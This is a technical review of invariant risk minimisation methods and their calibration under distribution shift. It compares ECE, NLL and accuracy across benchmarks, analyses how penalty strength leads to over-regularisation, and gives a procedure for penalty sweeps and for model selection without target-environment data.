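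Even a perfect switch from colour to shape would lower training accuracy by 10 points, because a colour-only predictor is right 85% of the time in training on average and a shape-only predictor 75%. The mirror-image pattern is stronger evidence than this loss. Suppose a model follows colour in a share $w$ of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then $50 + 35w$ percent in training and $50 - 40w$ percent in the test environment. As $w$ falls, both approach 50% almost symmetrically. A model that replaced colour with shape would bring both to 75%. The curves therefore suggest that much of what IRMv1 did during training was to weaken the effect of colour.

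### Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS

The next table gives the OOD ECE in the final version of the paper, in percentage points. Each figure is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.01 ± 1.07 | 13.05 ± 5.21 | 12.55 ± 1.39 | 10.20 |
| IRMv1 | 5.74 ± 1.42 | 12.97 ± 2.15 | 22.79 ± 0.85 | 13.83 |
| IB-IRM | 2.40 ± 0.64 | 11.98 ± 0.43 | 7.97 ± 2.29 | 7.45 |
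| BIRM | 4.45 ± 0.42 | 18.61 ± 1.80 | 9.94 ± 2.41 | 11.00 |
| IRM Game | 6.71 ± 1.09 | 12.16 ± 1.52 | 8.78 ± 1.23 | 9.22 |
| PAIR | 9.55 ± 0.80 | 7.03 ± 3.32 | 17.79 ± 2.96 | 11.45 |

IB-IRM's average comes from a clear win on Rotated MNIST, a shared win on VLCS and a middling result on PACS. On Rotated MNIST, its ECE is about 2 points below that of BIRM, the next best method, a gap much larger than the variation between seeds. On VLCS, it differs from IRM Game by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the ± values are standard deviations (the caption calls them variances). On PACS, IB-IRM, IRM Game, IRMv1 and ERM are indistinguishable. PAIR's ECE is lower than theirs by about 5 points or more, although it varies a lot between seeds.

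About four fifths of IB-IRM's average lead over IRM Game comes from Rotated MNIST, the simplest of the three datasets. Its average lead over ERM comes mostly from VLCS, and about a third from Rotated MNIST. A developer working with images like those in PACS would find little reason in these figures to choose IB-IRM over ERM.

Accuracy and NLL change the picture again:

| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
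|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3%, 0.41 | 73.8%, 1.07 | 70.0%, 0.97 | 77.4%, 0.82 |
| IRMv1 | 89.7%, 0.43 | 76.9%, 1.00 | 67.7%, 1.63 | 78.1%, 1.02 |
| IB-IRM | 85.4%, 0.48 | 75.5%, 0.87 | 69.5%, 0.88 | 76.8%, 0.74 |
| BIRM | 87.6%, 0.42 | 67.2%, 1.34 | 70.2%, 0.90 | 75.0%, 0.89 |
| IRM Game | 87.8%, 0.54 | 72.7%, 1.06 | 69.5%, 0.89 | 76.7%, 0.83 |
| PAIR | 82.7%, 0.66 | 76.0%, 0.75 | 67.9%, 1.25 | 75.5%, 0.89 |

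IB-IRM has by far the lowest ECE on Rotated MNIST, but ERM has the lowest NLL (0.41, compared with 0.48 for IB-IRM), and its accuracy is 2.9 percentage points higher. IB-IRM's probabilities match the observed frequencies more closely but are less informative, and the loss of information affects NLL more than the gain in calibration does. Reducing ERM's overconfidence would probably widen its lead in NLL. The comparison does not include an ERM model corrected in this way, so it does not show whether a developer should adopt IB-IRM or keep ERM and adjust its probabilities afterwards.

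IB-IRM does better on PACS and VLCS. Its NLL is lower than ERM's on both, and its accuracy is slightly higher on PACS and about the same on VLCS. However, PAIR has the lowest ECE and NLL on PACS, and IB-IRM, IRM Game and BIRM have almost the same NLL on VLCS.

IRMv1's result on VLCS is the worst in the table relative to the difficulty of the task. A model that assigned a probability of 20% to each of the five classes would have an NLL of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. IRMv1's NLL is 1.63, even though it picks the right class two thirds of the time. By this measure, its probabilities are no better than uniform ones, because its confident mistakes raise the NLL about as much as its correct answers lower it.

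### Accuracy was not equal

The stopping rule worked well only on VLCS, where the methods' accuracies are within 2.5 points of each other. They differ by up to 7 points on Rotated MNIST and almost 10 on PACS. These differences can affect ECE because it is calculated from the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the models are overconfident in every bin, as Yoshida and Naganuma assume, each method's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE.

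On PACS, average confidence is about 86% for BIRM and 87% for ERM. BIRM's ECE is 5.6 points higher only because its accuracy is 6.6 points lower. Similarly, PAIR's average confidence on Rotated MNIST is about 92%, compared with ERM's 93%, but PAIR is correct much less often. Both methods were less accurate than ERM without being more confident, so their high ECE is not evidence that their objectives inflate probabilities.

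On VLCS, however, IRMv1 was more confident than ERM (about 90% compared with 83%) and slightly less accurate. IB-IRM was less confident than ERM on Rotated MNIST (88% compared with 93%) and VLCS (77% compared with 83%), but not on PACS, where its calibration was also no better. This suggests that the bottleneck improves calibration by keeping the logits small, not necessarily by removing spurious features.

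### How much the seeds leave out

IB-IRM's average ECE is 2.8 points below ERM's (standard error about 1.2) and 1.8 points below IRM Game's (standard error about 0.6). These standard errors treat the ± values as standard deviations, and they are rough because they come from only three seeds. They also capture only the variation due to randomness in training. PACS and VLCS each have four environments that could serve as the target, and Rotated MNIST has six, but the study uses one from each dataset, so each average covers only three targets.

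The changes between version 3 of the paper and the final version show how much else can vary. All values are OOD ECE in percentage points.

| Method | PACS, version 3 | PACS, final | VLCS, version 3 | VLCS, final | Average, version 3 | Average, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.99 | 13.05 | 12.53 | 12.55 | 9.93 | 10.20 |
| IRMv1 | 13.35 | 12.97 | 11.90 | 22.79 | 9.74 | 13.83 |
| IB-IRM | 12.85 | 11.98 | 7.84 | 7.97 | 7.42 | 7.45 |
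| BIRM | 13.73 | 18.61 | 10.57 | 9.94 | 10.41 | 11.00 |
| IRM Game | 12.50 | 12.16 | 8.70 | 8.78 | 9.46 | 9.22 |
| PAIR | 12.46 | 7.03 | 10.34 | 17.79 | 10.23 | 11.45 |

IRMv1 went from slightly better than ERM to worst of all, almost entirely because its ECE on VLCS nearly doubled. The increase was 10.9 points, more than eight times the ± value in either version. PAIR improved by more than 5 points on PACS but got worse by more than 7 on VLCS. Random seeds cannot plausibly explain changes this large, so something in the tuning, the stopping rule or the code must have changed. Accuracy on Rotated MNIST also fell by 1.5 to 5.5 points for every method, which would fit a different stopping threshold.

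The ± values give little indication of how the same method would perform under another reasonable set-up. For example, the claim that PAIR is best on PACS depends entirely on the final version. In version 3, PAIR had an ECE of 12.46 on PACS, and ERM was the best of the six methods.

In both versions, IB-IRM ranks first and IRM Game second, and IB-IRM is better calibrated than ERM on Rotated MNIST and VLCS. Version 3 is the stronger evidence for IB-IRM on Rotated MNIST, because IB-IRM and ERM were almost equally accurate there (90.9% and 91.1%) while their ECEs were 1.58 and 5.27. IB-IRM's better calibration on that dataset does not require lower accuracy. But the same researchers ran both versions on the same targets, so the agreement between versions is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

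### Are invariance and equal calibration the same thing in practice?

For the final version, Yoshida and Naganuma added the variance of ECE across environments as a measure of invariance. They even call invariance and cross-environment calibration "empirically equivalent". The claim matters because researchers can compute ECE if they have labels, but they can't directly observe whether a network has learnt invariant features from photographs.

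IRM Game has a slightly lower average ECE variance than IB-IRM (9.22 compared with 9.36), although the caption of the paper's table favours IB-IRM. These variances are in squared percentage points and correspond to standard deviations of about 3.0 and 3.1 points, so the two methods are practically tied. (The ±27.59 beside IRM Game's average is probably a misprint, since it matches the sum of the method's variances on the three datasets.) But IRM Game's OOD ECE is 1.8 points higher. If ECE variance measured invariance, the two methods would be about equally invariant, and IB-IRM's advantage would be its lower OOD ECE.

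They also plot calibration error in the training environments against calibration error in the target. A model on the diagonal is equally well calibrated in both. IB-IRM lies relatively close to the diagonal on Rotated MNIST and VLCS, and PAIR does on PACS. Each method has the lowest OOD ECE on those datasets, and models with smaller errors generally lie closer to the diagonal. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that invariance requires good calibration.

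Part of this trend is arithmetic, because ECE cannot be negative. If a model's errors in training and in the target are both below 3 points, they differ by less than 3 points, whereas a model with an error of 18 points in the target can be up to 18 points off the diagonal. Models with small errors would therefore tend to lie near the diagonal even if the two errors were unrelated. The invariant model that is overconfident by 10 points everywhere lies exactly on the diagonal, although it is not well calibrated.

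The most direct evidence for the claim is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They show the features from the last layer of a small convolutional network trained on Rotated MNIST with IRMv1 and with IB-IRM. IB-IRM had the lower ECE variance across the six angles. Its ten classes also formed similar groups in the training environments and the target, while IRMv1's groups changed between them.

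This comparison covers only two methods on one dataset, and t-SNE plots can differ between runs on the same data. More fundamentally, similar features in two environments do not establish invariance in IRM's sense, which concerns how the label depends on the features. In Colored MNIST, for example, both colours are equally common in every environment, so a representation that recorded only colour would produce the same plot in each, even though the relationship between colour and label reverses in the test environment. Stable features are more relevant on Rotated MNIST, where the main difficulty is that the upright digits are unfamiliar, but they still do not show that feature similarity is equivalent to IRM's invariance.

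Equivalence would also require that equal ECE across environments implies invariance. The colour-only predictor with 85% confidence is a counterexample, because it has the same ECE in both training environments but is not invariant. Testing the claim would require a dataset with known invariant features, so that ECE variance could be compared with a direct measure of reliance on the spurious ones. On Colored MNIST, a simple measure is how much the predicted probability changes when each digit is recoloured. The results for Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS support a weaker claim, that methods differ in calibration even when their accuracy is similar.

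### Later measurements

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) measured accuracy and ECE again for ERM, IRMv1 and BIRM in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. They added BLO, a newer method that keeps IRM's two levels of optimisation but simplifies the lower one. They used ResNet-18, a common image network with about 11.7 million parameters, throughout. Besides Colored MNIST, PACS and VLCS, they used Colored FashionMNIST, which applies the same colouring to pictures of clothing. The table gives test accuracy, then ECE in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

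| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9%, 57.9 | 28.4%, 54.4 | 76.7%, 12.8 | 57.7%, 22.1 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7%, 10.4 | 74.3%, 17.8 | 75.5%, 14.7 | 58.4%, 22.8 |
| BIRM | 66.5%, 10.1 | 75.5%, 19.6 | 76.3%, 12.9 | 56.7%, 22.8 |
| BLO | 67.2%, 13.7 | 67.3%, 10.4 | 71.3%, 18.4 | 51.2%, 17.8 |

Results on the two coloured datasets, where the spurious correlation reverses, confirm that IRMv1 and BIRM have a large advantage over ERM. On PACS and VLCS, neither is better calibrated than ERM. BLO has a lower ECE than ERM on VLCS but is less accurate, and on PACS it is worse on both measures. Averaging over all four datasets would give ERM an ECE of 36.8 and the other methods 15 to 16, but this difference comes almost entirely from the coloured datasets.

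Model selection on the coloured datasets again relied on labels from the test environment. The penalty weight was 1,000,000 for the coloured datasets but only 1 for PACS and VLCS. With such a weak penalty, it is unsurprising that IRMv1 and ERM gave similar results on those two datasets.

Two of the more striking results in the earlier comparison do not reappear. BIRM's ECE on PACS is 12.9 here, close to the 13.73 in version 3 of that comparison and well below the 18.61 in its final version. On VLCS, IRMv1 is about as well calibrated as ERM, whereas the earlier comparison found it 10 points worse. The VLCS results are not directly comparable, because Yoshida and Slavakis tested on SUN09 instead of PASCAL VOC and used a fixed $\lambda$.

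IRMv1 may offer little protection in large networks because a small training loss forces its penalty to be small. If the summed training loss is at most $\delta$, the penalty in each training environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative in the penalty can change. The penalty is therefore close to zero once a network has memorised its training data. In the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST training data, IRMv1's penalty approached zero, while its accuracy and calibration in the test environment stayed below those of two modified versions.

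The modified versions square the derivative for each case before averaging. In a task with two classes, the penalty becomes

$$J_e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\big((\sigma(z)-y)\,z\big)^2\big].$$

Errors of opposite sign can no longer cancel, but a calibrated model now incurs a penalty too. $J_e$ is 0.23 in every environment for the shape-only predictor with 75% confidence, but still zero for the constant prediction of 50%. When labels are noisy, this term favours lower confidence even if the model's confidence is already correct. One version adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments. The other puts extra weight on the environment with the largest $J_e$, and may give the rest negative weights to simulate more extreme environments.

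For IRMv1, these changes lowered the average ECE from 16.4 to 16.1 and 15.2. Some entries for modified versions of BIRM and BLO repeat the neighbouring column and do not fit the printed averages, so they are probably copying errors. The entries for the unmodified methods in the table above do not have this problem.

Yoshida is the first author of both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. It also leaves out IB-IRM, PAIR and IRM Game, so it cannot confirm or refute IB-IRM's lead. None of the other works named so far repeats the six-way comparison. Liu and colleagues (2026) measure calibration across environments, but they do so to select a checkpoint. The evidence that IB-IRM is the best calibrated of these methods therefore comes from one research group and three target environments.

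The comparison also leaves open whether its findings hold for large pretrained models. Yoshida and Naganuma cite an earlier finding that an information bottleneck improved the OOD performance of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, and suggest studying compression in such models. That finding concerns generalisation, and they report no calibration results for CLIP. A pretrained model starts with features learnt from far more varied data, so a penalty that helps a smaller network may have much less to correct.

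Results on images may not carry over to other kinds of data. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) reviews methods for graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected data such as citation or social networks. Several of these methods train for invariance across environments, but according to Bahi they are designed to improve accuracy, and nobody has evaluated their calibration. Bahi also notes that graph networks are often underconfident on data like their training data, whereas image classifiers are typically overconfident. If IB-IRM achieves its low ECE mainly by lowering confidence, the same bottleneck could worsen the calibration of an underconfident graph network.

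## How to set the penalty and recognise over-regularisation

A stronger penalty can lower a model's OOD ECE because the model stops using a spurious feature, or because its predictions become so uncertain that they can no longer be far wrong. The second case is over-regularisation. ECE can fall by the same amount in either case, so anyone tuning $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ also needs to check accuracy, confidence and NLL.

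### Two routes to a lower ECE

The table shows seven predictors in the test environment of the two-feature example, where colour matches the label 10% of the time. ECE is in percentage points, and each confidence level has its own bin.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM ($\lambda = 0$) | 10% | 74% | 64 | 1.38 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 75% | 72% | 42 | 0.86 |
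| IRMv1, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 75% | 76% | 32 | 0.61 |
| shape only, 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.56 |
| colour only, 85% | 10% | 85% | 75 | 1.72 |
| colour only, 60% | 10% | 60% | 50 | 0.88 |
| constant, 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

From ERM to shape-only, ECE falls for a good reason, though it lags well behind accuracy, which is already 75% at $\lambda = 100$.

Lowering the colour-only predictor's confidence from 85% to 60% cuts its ECE by a third and its NLL by half, but the predictor still gets 90% of cases wrong. The constant predictor ignores its input, yet it has an ECE of zero and also beats ERM on accuracy and NLL. On data like Colored MNIST, beating ERM is therefore weak evidence that a penalty works. The constant predictor is a better baseline, and only IRMv1 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and the shape-only predictor beat it on both accuracy and NLL.

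### The sweeps on Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST

Yoshida and Naganuma varied $\lambda$ for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and found that OOD ECE fell as $\lambda$ grew. For IB-IRM, OOD ECE fell both when they raised $\gamma$ with $\lambda$ fixed at 10,000 and when they raised $\lambda$ with $\gamma$ fixed at 10,000. Raising $\gamma$ also increased OOD accuracy and shrank the gap between training and test calibration error almost to zero. Yoshida and Naganuma take this as evidence that the bottleneck promotes invariant features.

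However, a network that switched from relying on colour to guessing would produce the same three trends. Its test accuracy would rise from well below 50% to 50%, its ECE would fall, and its calibration errors in training and test would both approach zero. The trends are evidence of invariant features only where accuracy rises clearly above 50% and confidence rises with it.

The version 3 plot of OOD ECE against OOD accuracy, with its reference lines for 100% and 50% confidence, makes this easier to judge. A change in confidence alone moves a point vertically, and a change in accuracy moves it sideways. A network with 20% accuracy can cut its ECE from 80 points to 30 just by dropping from 100% to 50% confidence, with no gain in accuracy. The points for IRMv1, IB-IRM and BIRM also moved right, so their accuracy did improve. But above 50% accuracy, if a network's confidence stays at 50%, its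 ECE rises by one point for each point of accuracy it gains.

The $\lambda$ sweep in version 3 looks worse on Rotated MNIST. ECE again falls as $\lambda$ grows, but accuracy also falls sharply, and Yoshida and Naganuma warn against over-regularisation. Rotated MNIST has no colour shortcut whose removal could explain the drop in accuracy. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have 10% confidence and about 10% accuracy, so its ECE would be close to zero while its NLL would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Since training and target accuracy rise and fall together on this dataset, the drop should also appear on held-out data from the training environments.

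### How a bottleneck shrinks correct probabilities

A penalty on the size of the logits can spoil a model that already uses the right feature. Take a predictor that uses only shape, with logit $+s$ or $-s$, and let it minimise cross-entropy plus $(\gamma/2)s^2$ in each environment. The IRMv1 term is left out for now. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(s) = 0.75 - \gamma s.$$

Without a penalty, confidence is 75%, which is correct. Any positive $\gamma$ pulls it below that:

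| $\gamma$ | Logit $s$ | Confidence | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75.0% | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 74.0% | 1.0 | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 67.6% | 7.4 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 55.0% | 20.0 | 0.648 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 50.6% | 24.4 | 0.687 |

Accuracy is 75% in every row and every environment, so it does not reveal over-regularisation. ECE variance does not either, because the error is the same in every environment. The signed gap does, because confidence falls further below accuracy as the penalty grows. If the predictor had started out overconfident at 85%, a growing penalty would first have reduced its ECE from 10 points to zero and then increased it. The gap changes sign at the point where more shrinkage starts to do harm.

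Adding the IRMv1 term makes the change abrupt. For a shape-only predictor, that term is zero at both 75% and 50% confidence. If $\lambda$ is very large, only these two confidence levels keep the total loss low, and the constant 50% prediction has the lower loss once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.22. A small increase in $\gamma$ past this value can therefore replace a perfectly calibrated predictor with one that gives no information about the label.

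The variance of the logits $\pm s$ is $s^2$, so a penalty weight of 0.22 in this example corresponds to $\gamma = 0.11$ in the IB-IRM formula. The smallest positive $\gamma$ in Yoshida and Naganuma's search was 1. If their penalty acted on the logits, as their formula implies, the grid may have been too coarse to include mild compression. If it acted on an earlier layer, the weights in later layers could have grown to compensate, and their $\gamma$ values would not be comparable with the one in this example.

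### Calibration error and refinement error

NLL alone cannot show whether a penalty has removed information or only shrunk the probabilities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give a practical way to separate the two. For a proper loss such as NLL or the Brier score, calibration error is the part of a model's expected loss that the best recalibration would remove. What remains is the refinement error of the model $f$:

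$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f).$$

The function $g$ may relabel the outputs in any way, for example by turning every 55% into 75%. Refinement error therefore measures how well the outputs distinguish the classes, whatever the numbers themselves are. Subtracting it from the loss of the best constant prediction gives the sharpness:

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \min_{c\ \text{constant}} \mathrm{Risk}(c) - \mathcal{R}(f).$$

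Here is the split for the two-feature example, using NLL on the two training environments pooled together:

| Predictor | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.354 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| colour only, 60% | 0.572 | 0.149 | 0.423 | 0.270 |
| shape only, 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| shape only, 55% | 0.648 | 0.086 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| constant, 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

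The colour-only predictor with 60% confidence and the correct shape-only predictor have almost the same NLL, and both are well above ERM. For the colour-only predictor, much of the increase is calibration error, a sign of shrinkage. For the shape-only predictor, all of it is refinement error, because the predictor does not use the information in colour. Multiplying the logits by 5.5 fully corrects a shape-only predictor whose confidence has shrunk to 55%, bringing it back to 75%, but no correction can help the constant predictor.

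Choosing $\lambda$ by refinement error alone is unsafe. In the training environments, this error is lowest for ERM, which uses every feature, so minimising it would set $\lambda$ to zero. Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement error shows where a rise in loss comes from, but not whether the lost information was spurious. Determining that requires comparing the environments, for example by their observed outcome frequencies at the same model output.

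Nobody can search over all functions $g$ in practice, so Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which has one parameter. They use the validation loss after scaling to estimate refinement error, and the drop in loss to estimate calibration error. They note that the refinement estimate can overfit small validation sets. Temperature scaling also cannot correct errors of opposite sign at different confidence levels, so some calibration error may be counted as refinement error.

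They also showed that calibration error and refinement error generally reach their minimum at different settings. For a ResNet-18 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, calibration error was lowest earlier in training than refinement error. They then analysed logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, on data with two Gaussian classes. In this model, refinement depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration depends on whether the vector's size, which sets the confidence, matches how well its direction separates the classes. In one example, choosing the penalty by refinement and correcting the probabilities afterwards lowered cross-entropy by 2%, and the reduction reached 25% in the most favourable cases they explored.

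This work gives a reason to doubt that a single value of $\gamma$ will produce both the most informative features and the right confidence, although it involves no change of environment and no invariance penalty.

### Why training can stop near 50% confidence

Arjovsky and colleagues cautioned that their penalty is not convex for a general representation, so gradient descent can end in a poor local minimum. In the two-feature example, one such minimum matches what happened on Colored MNIST. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the objective's global minimum gives the confidences in the first table, but there is also a local minimum where the logit is only about 0.002 in the direction of shape. The predictor at that local minimum is right 75% of the time in every environment, but its confidence is only 50.05%.

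The gradient shows why a network gets stuck there. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes the effect of the IRMv1 penalty as a changing weight on the ERM gradient. In the notation used for the penalty earlier, each environment's ERM gradient gets the factor

$$1 + 2\lambda g_e,$$

alongside another term that vanishes when the logits are near zero. An underconfident model has a negative $g_e$. Once $g_e$ drops below $-1/(2\lambda)$, the factor is negative and training pushes the model away from fitting the labels. For a shape-only predictor with a small logit, $g_e \approx -0.25s$, so learning stops at $s \approx 2/\lambda$. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) used a $\lambda$ of $10^8$ in its simulations with a small network, and at that strength the balance point would be a logit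 of 0.00000002.

At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a shape-only predictor ends at 50% confidence if it starts below about 63%, and at 75% if it starts above. New networks usually start with small logits, which put their confidence near 50%. This may be why the more accurate methods in the version 3 plot sat near the 50% line, though the example proves only that a predictor can get stuck at 50%, not that those networks did.

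A common remedy is to train with a weak penalty first. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) follows the original IRM experiments and imposes the large penalty only after 190 of 1,000 gradient steps. It chooses the size of that penalty from four values between 10,000 and 100,000, using held-out data from the training environments.

Waiting too long brings the opposite problem. Suppose a network already classifies every training case correctly with a logit of size $z$. Then

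$$g_e = -\frac{z}{1+e^z},$$

whose size peaks at $z \approx 1.28$, a confidence of 78%. Below that point the penalty pulls confidence towards 50%, and above it the penalty pushes confidence towards 100%. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves a related result for linear models on data that they can separate perfectly: the IRMv1 penalty prefers large margins, meaning predictions far from the decision boundary. Raising $\lambda$ on a network that has memorised its training data can therefore increase its overconfidence while leaving the spurious feature in place.

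The step at which the penalty starts needs tuning alongside $\lambda$, and it helps to plot mean training confidence against the number of steps. A fall to the base rate just after the penalty starts suggests over-regularisation, while confidence near 100% beforehand suggests that the penalty started too late.

The same $\lambda$ can also be much stronger on one task than on another. In a regression with squared error, multiplying all outcomes and predictions by 10 multiplies the loss by 100 and the IRMv1 penalty by 10,000, so the same $\lambda$ becomes 100 times as strong relative to the loss. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) reports that results can be fragile under such changes. On simple linear tests, IRM beat ERM in every case when the true weights came from a Gaussian with a spread parameter of 0.35, but ERM beat IRM in every case when the parameter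 was 0.1. In preliminary runs with the parameter set to 1, the learnt weights tended to zero, as one would expect if larger outputs let the penalty dominate.

### When the penalty removes useful information

A strong penalty can discard a feature that causes the outcome. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) shows this with two groups of causes, one that affects the outcome in every environment and one that affects it only in some. With $\lambda$ at 100 or 1,000, high enough for the penalty to dominate the loss, IRM suppressed the second group. A medical equivalent would be a symptom that matters in one region but not in another. This suppression follows from IRM's definition, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

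Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured the loss in accuracy on text. They trained a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. One task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. They inserted an actor's name into some reviews, linking Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. The name matched the label every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table gives test accuracy.

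| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| inserted name matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| no inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| inserted name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

At $\lambda = 100$, IRMv1 relied much less on the names, but its accuracy also fell by more than 4 points on reviews without an inserted name. This is a sign of over-regularisation, because ignoring the names should not lower accuracy on those reviews. At $\lambda = 10$, accuracy over all three kinds of review was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ERM and 70.4% at $\lambda = 100$, but most of the dependence on names remained. The reduction in dependence at $\lambda = 100$ may also be smaller than it looks, because opposite effects in the two classes partly cancel in Grunenwald and colleagues' measure.

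Their search over $\lambda$ in other tasks shows that the best value depends on how tempting the shortcut is. In one, the task was to tell thrillers from romances by plot description, and they inserted words that matched the label more often in one training environment than in the other. They flipped a share of the labels at random, which makes the real content less useful relative to the inserted words. With the correlation reversed at test time, accuracy was as follows:

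| Labels flipped | ERM | $\lambda=50$ | $\lambda=75$ | $\lambda=100$ | $\lambda=125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.6% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 68.5% | 63.6% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.7% |

With clean labels, accuracy is already declining at $\lambda = 100$, while with noisy labels it is still rising at the largest value tried. On news articles with clean labels, IRMv1 roughly matched ERM at $\lambda = 75$ (80.9% against 80.7%) but fell to 67.7%, 13 points below ERM, at $\lambda = 125$.

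Grunenwald and colleagues' table of search results does not support their conclusions that every IRM setting beat ERM and that the exact $\lambda$ hardly matters. Where a hidden common cause linked the inserted words to the label, ERM beat all four IRM settings at every noise level on all three datasets, and the smallest $\lambda$ was usually the best of the four. The search used a single seed, and some values change sharply between settings. In one series on news articles, accuracy falls from 79.7% at $\lambda = 100$ to 61.2% at $\lambda = 125$. These results are all accuracies, so they do not show whether confidence also shrank.

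### Running a sweep

The following steps need labelled, held-out cases from each training environment. A labelled sample from the target makes the verdict much firmer.

1. Vary $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ on a logarithmic scale and include zero for both. Powers of ten from 1 to 10,000 are a reasonable start for $\lambda$. For $\gamma$, start at 0.01 or lower. Refine the grid wherever accuracy or confidence changes abruptly, and use several seeds, because a sudden drop may affect only one of them.

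2. For every setting and each environment, plot accuracy, mean confidence, the signed calibration gap and NLL above one another, with the penalty on the horizontal axis. Add NLL after temperature scaling as a fifth curve. Keep the gaps for separate bins too, since at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ in the two-feature example mean confidence is within a point of accuracy in the test environment while ECE is 32 points.

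3. Draw the constant predictor on the same plots. It assigns each class its share of the training labels. A setting whose NLL is no better than the constant's has no usable probabilities, however low its ECE. If NLL after scaling is no better either, the information itself is probably gone.

4. Compare methods at matched accuracy. Each method's sweep gives a curve of ECE against accuracy, and the fair comparison is between points on those curves with the same accuracy, not between each method's lowest ECE. If the curves do not overlap in accuracy, there is no fair comparison of ECE to make, and NLL is the better basis.

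5. On labelled target data, reject settings whose ECE falls while NLL rises. An overconfident shape-only predictor with 85% confidence has an ECE of 10 points and an NLL of 0.60, whereas the constant has an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.69. Choosing by ECE would pick the constant. In the training environments this rule is too strict when the shift is in a correlation, because dropping a shortcut raises NLL there even if the model does everything right. Moving from ERM to shape-only raises it from 0.354 to 0.562. There, reject a setting if the rise comes mainly from calibration error and confidence is below accuracy, or if sharpness is close to zero.

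6. Repeat the most promising setting with the training cases assigned to environments at random. The environments then no longer differ, so the penalty has no information about which features are unstable. If ECE improves as much as before, the penalty was only lowering confidence, and a simpler correction could do the same.

7. If the suspected shortcut is known, edit it in held-out inputs, for instance by recolouring digits or removing names. A model that has dropped the shortcut gives nearly the same probability before and after the edit. So does a model that always outputs 50%, so check accuracy and sharpness on the edited inputs as well.

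## How to select a model without data from the target environment

A penalty sweep produces many trained models, each saved at several points in training, and the developer must choose one of these checkpoints to use. Developers normally choose by validation accuracy, but here the only labelled data come from the training (source) environments, and accuracy on those is a poor guide to accuracy in the target environment. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, Liu and colleagues picked the checkpoints with the highest source accuracy. These averaged 84.1% on held-out source images but only 42.7% at a new camera location. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same kind of mismatch and attributes much of it to validation data that contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

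Scoring the probabilities instead of the answers does not solve this problem. In the two-feature example, ERM beats the shape-only predictor on both accuracy and NLL in the source environments, even though its probabilities fail in the test environment.

Liu and colleagues prove that no rule based on source data alone can find the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target. If two checkpoints label an image differently, one possible target consists only of that image with the first checkpoint's label correct, and another consists only of that image with the second's label correct. The source data are the same in both cases, so the rule must choose the same way. These targets are artificial, but the two-feature example has more natural ones. The shape-only model is better if colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in the target, and the colour-only model is better if it agrees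 85% of the time. Every selection rule therefore rests on an assumption about how the target differs from the sources.

### DomainBed's protocols

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this assumption belongs to the training method, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. DomainBed offers three protocols:

| Protocol | Data that decide | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | held-out cases from all sources, pooled | the target resembles the sources |
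| Leave-one-domain-out | each source in turn, scored by a model trained without it | sources and target come from one population of environments |
| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | labelled cases from the target | target labels are available |

Leave-one-domain-out validation comes closest to estimating performance in an unseen environment, but for every setting it needs an extra training run per training environment. It also fails on the two-feature example, because colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and so predicts the label better than shape whichever environment is left out. With only two training environments, each model trains on just one, so an invariance penalty has no second environment to compare.

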